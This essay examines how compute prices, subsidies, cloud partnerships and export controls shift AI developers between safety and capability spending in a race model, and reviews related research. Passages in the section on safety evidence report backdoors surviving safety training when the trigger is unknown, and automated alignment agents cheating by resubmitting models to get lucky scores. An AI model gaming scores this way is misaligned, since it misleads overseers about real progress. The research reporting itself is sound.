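### A larger prize can act like cheaper compute

Suppose winning is worth V dollars, a disaster costs each developer d·V dollars, and a unit of compute costs R dollars. A developer's expected payoff in dollars is then

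V·[σq − (1 − σ)·d − (R/V)·(Xs + Xp)].

Multiplying the whole bracket by V makes the payoff larger without changing which purchase is best. The choice depends on R only through R/V, the price r in the model. If the prize doubles and the rent on a chip stays the same, developers behave as if the rent had halved. In the contest of Díaz-García and colleagues, a player's bid likewise depends on its unit cost divided by the value it puts on the prize.

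The price that matters for safety can therefore fall while the price of chips rises. If a levy raised rents by 50 percent while the expected prize doubled, rents relative to the prize would fall by 25 percent.

The equivalence holds only if the loss from a disaster grows in proportion to the prize. That is plausible for a company whose main loss would be its own market value, because its share price would already reflect part of a larger prize. It is less plausible for losses such as the lives of the people who run the company, because those don't grow with the market.

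A growing prize is a greater concern than Claim 1 alone would suggest if the dollar cost of a disaster stays fixed, because the disaster then costs a smaller fraction of the prize and developers worry less about it. In the example with a theta of 2, doubling the prize lowers sigma from 0.81 to 0.80 if the disaster cost grows along with it, but to 0.75 if the disaster cost stays fixed. With a theta of 0.5, doubling the prize raises sigma to 0.83 if the disaster cost grows, but leaves it at about 0.81 if the disaster cost stays fixed.

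### Are the effects large enough to matter?

Doubling the price is a big intervention, but in the two examples it changes the chance of disaster by only one or two percentage points. With a theta of 2, even a tenfold price rise brings sigma to only about 0.85, although each developer then buys 88 percent less compute. Halving the chance of disaster from 19 to 9.5 percent would take a price about a hundred times as high. Getting the sign of the effect wrong does more harm, since with a theta of 0.5 a tenfold price rise lowers sigma to 0.74.

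Jensen's *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* says that changing prices alone does not look "especially promising" as a way to improve safety. It suggests attaching conditions to prices, such as a discount for developers who pass a safety audit.

In other models, rules other than a price rise can improve safety much more. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and a common limit on the share of compute used for capability research lowers it to about 4 percent. The comparison with a price rise is rough, because Gan's laboratories start from a far more dangerous position and gain safety knowledge over time.

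There are two reasons not to dismiss the compute price entirely. First, a small reduction in the probability of a very large harm can still be valuable. When theta is 2, doubling the price reduces the probability of a disaster by 1.2 percentage points. If a disaster would harm the rest of the world by ten times the value of the prize, that reduction is worth about 12 percent of the prize.

The other is that the small effect at a high theta comes largely from the assumption that developers start out holding back heavily on capability for fear of a disaster, and relax as soon as they become safer. Real developers might not hold back this much, and might not reallocate their compute so readily. If the developers in the example kept two thirds of their compute for safety and halved both safety and capability compute after the price doubled, sigma would rise by five percentage points instead of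 one. Neither number is a forecast. The result depends heavily on how developers respond, which nobody has measured in the model's terms.

### What if some developers leave the race?

Claim 1 holds the number of developers fixed, although expensive compute might drive out the weaker ones.

The plain contest of Díaz-García and colleagues gives one reason to doubt that more expensive compute would drive players out. A player stays out if its unit cost, relative to the value it puts on the prize, is too high compared with its rivals'. With three players, the weakest drops out when its relative cost is at least the sum of the other two. Doubling everyone's unit cost doubles both sides of that comparison, so nobody leaves, even if the players are unequal.

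A fixed levy per chip-hour could even attract a weak competitor. Suppose three players value the prize equally and have unit costs of 1, 1 and 2.5. The third player competes only if its unit cost is less than the sum of the other two, so it stays out. A charge of 1 per unit raises the costs to 2, 2 and 3.5, and the third player joins because 3.5 is less than 2 + 2. The charge has reduced its cost disadvantage relative to its rivals.

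This contest leaves out disasters and fixed costs. The lack of fixed costs is a serious omission here, because a real developer has to pay for staff and buildings before it trains anything. In the example with a theta of 0.5, doubling the compute price reduces each developer's expected payoff from 0.189 to 0.169 of the prize. A developer whose other costs came to 0.18 of the prize would expect a profit before the increase and a loss after it. It might still stay in the contest, because leaving wouldn't protect it from a disaster caused by its rival.

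With a theta of 2, however, the higher price makes both developers better off. It restrains both of them at once and makes the prize more secure, so their payoffs rise from 0.249 to 0.257 even after they pay the higher price for compute. The price rise therefore gives them no new reason to leave.

If a higher compute price makes a developer leave, the effect on safety can reverse. With a third identical developer added to the example where theta is 0.5, sigma starts at 0.71. If the price doubles and all three stay, sigma falls to 0.69, consistent with Claim 1. If one leaves, sigma rises to 0.79, because there is one fewer source of danger. This calculation assumes that every developer can cause a disaster and that the one that leaves is as careful as the others. A high price might instead drive out a small, careful company and leave larger, careless ones.

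The number of developers may also affect the result in another way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms with fixed resources and find that giving each firm more resources can either raise or lower the risk of doom once a firm reaches AGI, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Below that value, according to the University of Chicago, extra resources may improve safety because firms have enough to pursue it alongside capability. Restricting compute would then reduce safety when few firms compete and improve it when many do.

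This rule differs from Claim 1, in which the threshold for theta is α/β however many identical developers there are. Fixed resources alone don't explain the difference, because if the developers in the model of Jensen and colleagues had a fixed compute budget, the threshold would still be α/β, and in the example with a theta of 2 a doubled price would again bring sigma to about 0.82. A regulator who took both models seriously would have good reason to raise the price only if theta was high and many developers were competing.

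## Cheaper compute for one developer and not its rivals

Claim 1 assumes that developers are identical and pay the same price. When one developer gets a discount, it becomes more likely to win, and its rivals react to that as well as to their own prices. Jensen and colleagues find that the effect on safety depends on how large the discount is and who receives it.

### A subsidy so large that rivals can't keep up

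According to Claim 2, lowering one developer's compute price far enough can make a safe outcome as likely as anyone wants, provided that the developers lose something in a disaster (d is above zero). Jensen and colleagues illustrate this by keeping one developer's price at 1 and lowering the other's. Unless theta is low, safety at first gets worse, for much the same reason as in Claim 1. But as the price approaches zero, so does the chance of disaster. They attribute this to the rival becoming practically unable to compete, which lets the favoured developer stop concentrating on capability and use its cheap compute for safety.

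The table below shows how large the subsidy has to be. The percentages, which Jensen and colleagues did not publish, follow from their equations. Alpha, beta and d are 0.5, any developer can cause a disaster, and A differs between columns so that each developer starts with a 10 percent chance of causing one. The rival always pays the full price.

| Price that the favoured developer pays | Chance of disaster, theta = 2 | Theta = 0.5 | Theta = 0 |
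|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| One half | 19% | 18% | 17% |
| One tenth | 19% | 16% | 15% |
| One hundredth | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| One thousandth | 13% | 8% | 13% |

With a theta of 2, halving the price slightly raises the chance of disaster, from 19.0 to 19.4 percent, and a 90 percent discount just returns it to its starting level. Claim 2 describes the limit, which no realistic discount comes close to here. Jensen and colleagues warn against judging moderate subsidies by intuitions from extreme cases.

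The last column shows an exception to Claim 2 that they don't mention. The claim is false if any developer can cause a disaster and theta is zero or negative. The rival still pays full price for its safety work and will never spend more than it could gain, which limits how safe it becomes. In this example, the chance of disaster stays above 12 percent even if the favoured developer gets its compute for free. When theta is positive, the rival becomes safe because it largely gives up on capability, and a weak system is easy to make safe. The exception also disappears if only the winner can cause a disaster, since a rival with almost no chance of winning then adds almost no risk.

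Claim 2 also assumes that capability is useful only for winning, a limit that Jensen and colleagues acknowledge. A developer that valued advanced AI for its own sake would keep making its system more capable after its rivals had dropped out, and cheap compute would help. Revenue from existing systems gives real developers a reason to behave this way. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026.

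If the subsidy works, it does so by creating a near-monopoly. In the example with a theta of 0.5, a developer that pays a hundredth of the full price wins about 91 percent of the time, and one that pays a thousandth wins about 98 percent of the time. The model includes only the developers' payoffs and the chance of disaster. It leaves out the prices a monopolist could charge, the political power it might gain, and the possibility that the favoured developer is wrong about its own safety, in which case it would help to have a capable competitor that could find the mistake.

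Competition authorities already worry about much smaller advantages than the one a government would deliberately create by following Claim 2. MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) summarises a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. The staff thought partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers might affect access to computing resources and engineering talent.

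### Should the more productive developer get the subsidy?

Claim 3 concerns subsidies too small to drive either developer out. The two developers are identical except that one has a higher B, so it gets more capability from the same compute. Jensen and colleagues find that if any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive one is worse than subsidizing its rival when theta is low, and better when theta is high enough. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive one is better whenever theta is above −1.

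They plot a case in which one developer has twice the B of the other and a subsidised developer pays half price. The table below uses the same B and the same discount, with alpha, beta and d at 0.5 and any developer able to cause a disaster. The percentages are again new calculations from their equations. A is not the same in every row, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Theta | Nobody subsidised | More productive developer subsidised | Less productive developer subsidised | Both subsidised |
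|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 17.5% | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 21.1% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.8% | 9.1% |

When theta is zero, cheap compute makes any developer safer, and the best policy in the table is to subsidise both. If there is only enough money for one, it is better to subsidise the weaker developer. Subsidising the stronger one would widen the gap between them, and the weaker one would cut its safety work because it would have less chance of winning a prize worth protecting.

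With a theta of 2, subsidising the more productive developer is the best option, though only by a tenth of a percentage point. Jensen and colleagues explain that a bigger lead relieves some of the competitive pressure on that developer, making it more willing to spend on safety. Subsidising the less productive developer narrows the gap and gives both more reason to skimp on safety.

With a theta of 4, subsidising the more productive developer is still better than subsidising the other, but subsidising neither is best. Jensen and colleagues report the same pattern in their plot. It's easy to miss because their introduction recommends subsidising the more productive developer when capability strongly reduces safety, and doesn't mention that doing nothing may be better. For a government that doesn't have to give a subsidy, this result is probably the most useful part of Claim 3.

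The assumption about who can cause a disaster matters most when theta is between −1 and the point where the base-case recommendation changes. At a theta of zero, for example, the subsidy should go to the weaker developer if any developer can cause a disaster, but to the stronger one if only the winner can. The weaker developer probably won't win, so its carelessness matters less in the second case.

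### Helping the cautious developer

Whether the most cautious developer is the right one to subsidise depends partly on what "cautious" means. Jensen and colleagues test two meanings.

A developer may be cautious because it believes that safety is hard to achieve, which in the model means that A, the productivity of safety work, is low. Suppose the true A is 10 and a rival believes it is 100. Since the safety odds are proportional to A, the rival thinks its odds of avoiding a disaster are 90 to 1 when they are really 9 to 1, so it buys too little safety compute.

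According to Claim 4, if the two developers' beliefs about A differ enough, it is better to subsidise the one that thinks safety is harder. This holds for all values of the other parameters, but only if only the winner can cause a disaster. When the difference in beliefs is moderate, it can be better to subsidise the overconfident developer. When every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious one isn't always better, even if the difference is very large. A plausible reason is that the overconfident developer remains dangerous even if it loses, so helping its rival to win doesn't remove the threat.

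A developer may instead be cautious because it thinks a disaster would be very damaging, which means its d is high. According to Appendix C of the paper, subsidising this kind of developer often backfires. With d at 0.5 for one developer and 1 for the other, theta at zero, and the same alpha and beta as before, the equations give a 17.9 percent chance of disaster without a subsidy. Halving the cautious developer's compute price reduces that chance to 16.4 percent, but halving the other developer's price reduces it further, to 15.9 percent.

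| Meaning of "cautious" | Any developer can cause a disaster | Only the winner can cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Believes safety is hard to achieve (low A) | No general rule in favour of the cautious developer | Better to subsidise the cautious developer if beliefs differ enough |
| Believes a disaster is costly (high d) | Worse to subsidise the cautious developer at low theta; depends on other parameters at higher theta | The same, except that the cautious developer can be the better choice near a theta of zero if alpha is low and beta high |

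At higher theta, subsidising the more cautious developer (the one with the higher d) is better only with some combination of a high A, a low alpha, a low B, a high beta and a high starting price. In one of the paper's plots, subsidising the less cautious developer is better at every theta shown. When Jensen and colleagues multiply A by ten and halve B, subsidising the more cautious one becomes better once theta is high enough.

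They explain the backfiring through the rival's reaction. A developer that worries less about disaster gives way more easily to competitive pressure. If the more cautious developer gets cheap compute, its less cautious rival cuts back on safety to stay in the race, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for the extra danger. If the less cautious developer gets the subsidy instead, its lead allows it to be safer, and its cautious rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

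In the earlier example with a theta of 2 and identical developers, halving one developer's compute price makes its rival spend only about 2 percent less on safety and 2 percent more on capability. The equations suggest that the rival takes more risks because it is now less likely to win and so has less to lose in a disaster. This motive is slightly different from a wish to stay competitive.

Jensen and colleagues note that these considerations wouldn't apply to a developer that cared only about safety. They also assume that the subsidiser knows every developer's productivity and beliefs. A real subsidiser would have to rely partly on what developers told it, and every developer would want to look like the one that deserves cheap compute.

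### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants were paired as competing companies, and in each round both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

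The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, and a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

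Under the game's rules, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each on average, while two who always chose Unsafe would earn about 61 at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. From the second round onwards, participants in the experiment chose Unsafe on average 64 percent of the time at the lowest risk, and still did so 56 percent of the time at each of the two higher risks.

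Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a person's general willingness to take risks, which they measured with a choice between gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Their findings about falling behind come from exploratory analyses they ran afterwards.

The clearest of these findings is that participants tended to copy their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 2.3 times as high as after a rival chose Safe. The evidence that falling behind makes Unsafe choices more likely is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant (p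 = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the analysis left out the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.113). The estimate also applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the published coefficients add up to a slight tendency to choose Unsafe more often when further ahead.

This result is also hard to apply to subsidies because a player in the experiment could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. Nobody fell behind a careful competitor that had cheaper resources, which is the situation in Appendix C. Participants reacted more clearly to what their rival did than to the size of the gap. A subsidised developer that was visibly careful might therefore provoke less corner-cutting than a reckless one with the same lead, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

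Every participant in the experiment also had a rival, so it doesn't show how people would have behaved without competition. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. Players who lost the race faced no setback, so those who were far behind had little reason to be careful, much like the trailing developer in the model. The result somewhat supports the idea that people respond to a race as it develops, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism in Appendix C.

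### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-player race with seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. The human average was 56 percent, close to GPT-5.4-nano's, but individual people varied far more than separate runs of a single model usually did.

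In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano behaved somewhat as the falling-behind idea predicts. It chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent of the time when it was last. When Pham and colleagues told it to act as a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed. Leaders chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time, and players in last place 50 percent. They suspect this is because players who often choose Unsafe are more likely to take the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time whatever its position, unless its instructions gave it a different attitude to risk.

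It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. The game's results give little independent support to the idea that falling behind causes unsafe behaviour, because the pattern appeared in one model and depended on the wording of its instructions.

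### Cloud companies that invest in the developers they supply

The closest real counterpart to a subsidy for one developer is a partnership with a cloud company. FTC staff studied three of these for *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025): Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the three cloud companies, which also develop AI models themselves, have invested more than $20 billion in total. In return, they get certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights, according to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025).

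The sums have grown since then. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion of computing commitments it couldn't cancel, and by early 2026 its total long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's investors, suppliers and direct competitors.

None of this proves that Anthropic pays less for a unit of compute than an outsider would. An investment can help a developer pay its bill without lowering the price of a chip-hour. Money also flows from Anthropic back to the cloud companies. Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 sales through cloud marketplaces, and Reuters calculates that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of those sales. A cloud company could offer cheap compute and recover the discount through these fees. Outsiders can't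 easily work out the net effect, partly because the public version of Anthropic's share prospectus omits the total of its computing commitments, as International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out.

Even if the partners do get a discount, Claim 2 would not apply, because the partnerships support several strong developers at once. Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. Microsoft now sells computing power to Anthropic as well, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If the leading developers all get similar discounts, the effect on the race between them is closer to that of a general price cut, so Claim 1 applies better. Smaller developers without a partner fall further behind, which may reduce the number of companies able to cause a disaster but also reduces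 competition.

Anthropic also doesn't appear to have the security that a favoured developer would have under Claim 2. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI, and that it won't slow down alone. A developer in that position still has a strong reason to spend on capability.

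The partnerships may affect how much compute a developer can get more than what it pays. Anthropic says in its prospectus, as Tom's Hardware reports, that it has operated in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Jensen and colleagues instead assume that developers can always buy more at the going price. When chips are scarce, a cloud company that gives one developer priority leaves fewer for others, who then have to wait or pay more. Preferential access would therefore act like a subsidy for the partner and a levy on its rivals.

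### Export controls and the price of compute in China

Export controls such as the US rules of November 2026 can also create a price gap, by raising the price of useful computing work for Chinese developers while American developers pay much the same as before.

If the controls doubled the price of compute for one of two otherwise identical developers, the effect on the chance of disaster would depend on theta in the equations of Jensen and colleagues. With alpha, beta and d at 0.5, the chance would start at 19 percent, then fall to 18.3 percent if theta were 2 or rise to 20 percent if theta were 0.5. In the second case, the restricted developer's own chance of causing a disaster would rise from 10 to 11.4 percent. It would cut its safety compute, and although its weaker system would be easier to make safe, the difference wouldn't be enough to make up for the cut. A doubling is only an illustration,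 since the true price gap is uncertain and probably differs from one Chinese developer to another.

These numbers cover only the risk of an accident in a race between two developers. A government may restrict chips for military reasons, or because it thinks the other country's victory would itself be a disaster. The model can't account for those aims because it treats every developer's victory as equally valuable to the world. It also treats productivity as fixed, although a developer that can't get good chips has a strong reason to find ways to use fewer. Learning to do both its safety work and its capability work with half the compute would cancel the effect of a doubled price.

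According to Claim 3, if theta is high, it is safer to give an advantage to the developer that is already better at turning compute into capability, so export controls on the less productive side do less harm, or more good, than controls on the more productive side. If theta is low and any developer can cause a disaster, the opposite holds. Someone defending export controls on grounds of accident risk would therefore also need to know which side uses compute better, not just how quickly safety becomes harder as systems improve.

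## How the cost of safety changes as systems grow stronger

Most of the results so far depend on whether theta is greater than alpha/beta. The values in the worked examples, such as 0.5 for alpha and beta, are illustrations, and Jensen and colleagues don't claim to have measured them.

A researcher can find the sign of the price effect from θβ/α alone. This power, which we call the burden exponent, determines how fast safety compute must grow with capability compute to keep a developer equally safe. θ is greater than α/β exactly when the burden exponent is above 1. The exponent also doesn't depend on how anyone scores capability. If a new test squared every system's score, θ would halve and β would double, leaving the exponent unchanged.

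Beta has the best support of the three. The prediction error of language models falls as a power law in compute, data and model size, and Canale (2026) notes in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that some of these trends span more than seven orders of magnitude. However, these trends measure how well models predict text, which is not the same as winning a race. Jensen and colleagues also acknowledge that extra compute is inefficient unless training data grows with it, so a shortage of data would lower both beta and the burden exponent.

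### The evidence behind the safety equation

Jensen and colleagues support their safety equation with two early papers from Anthropic, whose largest models had 52 billion parameters.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave each model a 4,600-word prompt of example conversations and tested whether it ranked helpful, honest and harmless answers above worse ones. The prompt helped more as models grew. It made small models less capable but had little or no such effect on large ones.

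Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They first built preference models, which predict which answer a person would choose, and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size and of the amount of data. The full training lowered small models' scores on standard language tests. For models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores on tests without worked examples and left scores about the same on tests with them.

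At face value, these results suggest a low theta, because the side effects of safety training shrank as models grew. But measuring theta requires holding safety compute fixed while capability rises, and a larger model increases both because it needs more compute to process each training example. Jensen and colleagues concede in a footnote that the 2022 paper varied parameters, not compute, and reply only that the two are correlated. The results also tell us little about disasters, because the harms tested were modest. Crowdworkers tried to get the models to use toxic language or help plan a bank robbery.

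### Does safety effort grow faster than the model?

Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured how much effort it takes to keep a model at a fixed level of safety as it grows. He made two such measurements, fixing each analysis plan in advance. For the first, he reused public data on attacks against text classifiers. For the second, he trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct several faults, including sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off).

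| Fault | Growth of safety effort with model size (exponent) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of classifiers to attack | 0.60 | Effort grows more slowly than the model |
| False answers | −0.05 | Effort hardly changes |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | Effort grows more slowly than the model |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor | None | Undetermined |

An exponent of 0.60 means that a model ten times as large needs about four times the effort to resist attacks equally well. These exponents are burden exponents if capability compute grows in proportion to model size. If a developer also increases training data along with model size, as efficient training requires, capability compute grows with the square of model size and the burden exponents are half as large. Either way, the three clear results fall below 1. If Claim 1 applies to faults like these, a higher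 compute price would make them more common.

This may not hold for the most dangerous systems, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. The exponents rose towards 1 among the larger models. Trainers who knew the trigger could easily remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples, but when they didn't know it, the backdoor survived ordinary safety training at four of five model sizes. A developer worried about a hidden flaw in a powerful system wouldn't know the trigger either.

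Canale also proves that if the total effort is a sum of power laws, an exponent estimated from small models will be too low for larger ones. As an invented example, suppose correcting one fault initially takes 90 units of effort and grows with model size with an exponent of 0.5, while correcting another takes 10 units and grows with an exponent of 1.5. The exponent for the total starts at 0.6. In a model nine times as large, both faults take equal effort and the exponent is 1. At a hundred times the original size, it is about 1.4 because the second fault accounts for most of the effort. A developer could therefore cross the threshold in Claim 1 as its models grow.

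The effect of model size on safety also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3 models on the same kind of data. Under the standard method, safety got sharply worse as models grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Under a method that presents the material in stages, the share of harmful answers to unfamiliar questions stayed between 2 and 8 percent at every size. In the terms of the model, theta was clearly positive under the standard method and close to zero under the staged one. The experiment covered only three sizes, with one training run for each.

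A positive theta means that safety falls when safety compute stays the same, so slow improvement in safety should not be mistaken for a high theta. For example, *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) finds that, across 18 open models, the safety of robot plans improved with model size, but only 0.45 times as fast as planning ability. More worryingly, the models' intention to act safely, as the paper measures it, stayed between 38 and 57 percent regardless of size, and most of the improvement in safety came from better planning.

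### Capability lost to safety training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much capability a model loses in safety training. It used s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. In the table below, accuracy is the model's average over three tests of mathematics and science, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully.

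| Stage | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with brief refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Brief refusals removed nearly all the harmful answers, but left the model worse at these tests than before it learned to reason. Reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model remained more harmful than it was originally. On another model, LIMO32B, reasoned refusals lowered the science test score by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers.

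The safety training itself took eight chips 10 to 15 minutes, which costs at most $4 at $2 a chip-hour. The safety tax here is the lost accuracy, so a change in the compute price would hardly affect it, except by changing the cost of winning that accuracy back. Jensen and colleagues don't model this kind of tax, because safety compute never lowers capability in their equations.

The jump in harmful answers after reasoning training is closer to what theta describes, since capability rose while nobody did any safety work. The odds of a harmless answer fell from about 5 to 1 to about 2 to 3. That implies a theta of about 4.6 if capability is measured by accuracy, or about 2.2 if it is measured by the odds of a correct answer. Both values are new calculations and describe only one model. Both are high, but ten minutes of training with brief refusals then raised the odds of a harmless answer above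 100 to 1. Safety compute was so effective here that the burden exponent could still be low.

Later work treats the lost capability as a fault in the training method. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) and *SAVeR²* (2026) both propose training meant to avoid the loss. They count only lost capability as the tax, so the tax is zero if the model scores as well as before, however much the developer spent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

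There are few measurements of what safeguards cost to run. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) tests a method for keeping a group of AI agents coordinated. The group used about 6 percent more tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) with the method than without it. In two of three tests, the coordinated group beat a single agent that used more tokens on repeated attempts, and in the third it matched that agent. The tests covered mathematics and data analysis, so the 6 percent figure can't be used as an estimate of the cost of monitoring for catastrophic misuse.

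### How much safety does extra compute buy?

Alpha measures how much extra safety compute helps when the method stays the same, but most published progress comes from better methods. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), AI auditors search for one known misbehaviour in another AI agent. They needed 2.2 times less compute to find it with 80 percent probability when each wave of auditors could build on a review of the previous wave. In the equations, this improvement raises A, the productivity of safety work, rather than alpha. If alpha is 0.5, A rises by 48 percent.

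Alpha may not be constant in this kind of search. Suppose each independent attempt has a 5 percent chance of exposing a fault. After 31 attempts, the odds are about 4 to 1 that the testers have found it. After 62, they are about 23 to 1. Doubling the compute has multiplied the odds by about six, far more than it would with any value of alpha in the worked examples. But if these attempts can never expose the fault, more compute doesn't help and alpha is zero.

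In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used compute to replace much of the researcher's work. Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time, from a list of ten that included deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and tried again after seeing the score. This went on for up to 48 hours. An automatic check rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general capability.

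The highest-scoring methods reduced all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 experienced researchers. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans spent at most eight hours on an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

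An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. Training 150 models at $2 a chip-hour adds about $150. The search therefore costs roughly as much as eight hours of a researcher's time. This rough calculation leaves out the initial reading and the scoring.

In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment test covering the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

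If compute can do the work of safety researchers, alpha should rise, because developers could then meet more of safety work's needs by buying chips. That would raise the threshold alpha/beta and weaken the case for more expensive compute. But automating capability research would raise beta and lower the threshold again. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. The harder alignment failures may appear only when a system works for days, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

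The results may also be untrustworthy. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a lucky score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives more weight to the risk that honest research contains errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer that relied on such flawed research would overestimate A and, like the overconfident developer in Claim 4, buy too little safety compute.

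### Safety tax functions

Safety might be harder to achieve at some stages of AI development than at others. A safety tax function gives the safety spending needed at each level of capability to keep the risk acceptable, with safety and capability measured in the same unit, such as dollars invested. The curve flattens once somebody finds a lasting solution to a problem, but it keeps rising for problems such as computer security, where each advance creates new work.

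The curve is easiest to read on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the amount by ten. A constant safety tax, such as $1 of safety for every $10 of capability, is a straight line at 45 degrees on these axes. In the equations of Jensen and colleagues, the line that keeps a developer's safety odds constant is also straight, and its slope is the burden exponent. A slope of 1 means a constant tax, which is the borderline in Claim 1. Alpha determines the distance between the lines for different levels of risk. If alpha is 0.5, improving the odds tenfold at the same capability takes a hundred times as much safety compute.

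In reality the slope may change along the way, as in this invented example.

| Capability spending | Safety spending needed | Safety per $100 of capability | Slope to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $1 | 1.5 |
| $10 million | $300,000 | $3 | 2 |
| $100 million | $30 million | $30 | 1 |
| $1 billion | $300 million | $30 | 0.3 |
| $10 billion | $600 million | $6 | |

The ratio of safety to capability plausibly peaks at some point, because weak systems need little protection and a mature field has already done most of its safety research. If theta changes slowly enough for Claim 1 to hold at each point, more expensive compute would help while the ratio was rising and hurt once it was falling. A government that relied on measurements from last year's models could therefore be wrong about whether more expensive compute helps or hurts.

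### Keeping expensive safeguards for a few tasks

One proposal is to reserve costly safeguards for the few tasks that might end in catastrophe. A developer might use a heavily vetted model for those tasks, or have several other models check every step.

If these tasks account for a fraction f of the computing bill, and the safeguards multiply their cost by m, the whole bill rises by a fraction f × (m − 1). If f is 0.1 percent and m is 100, the bill rises by 9.9 percent. If f is 1 percent, it roughly doubles. The dangerous tasks' share of computing can be larger than their share of all tasks. If they include long research projects, for example, one task in a thousand could use 2 percent of the computing, and the same safeguards would nearly triple the bill.

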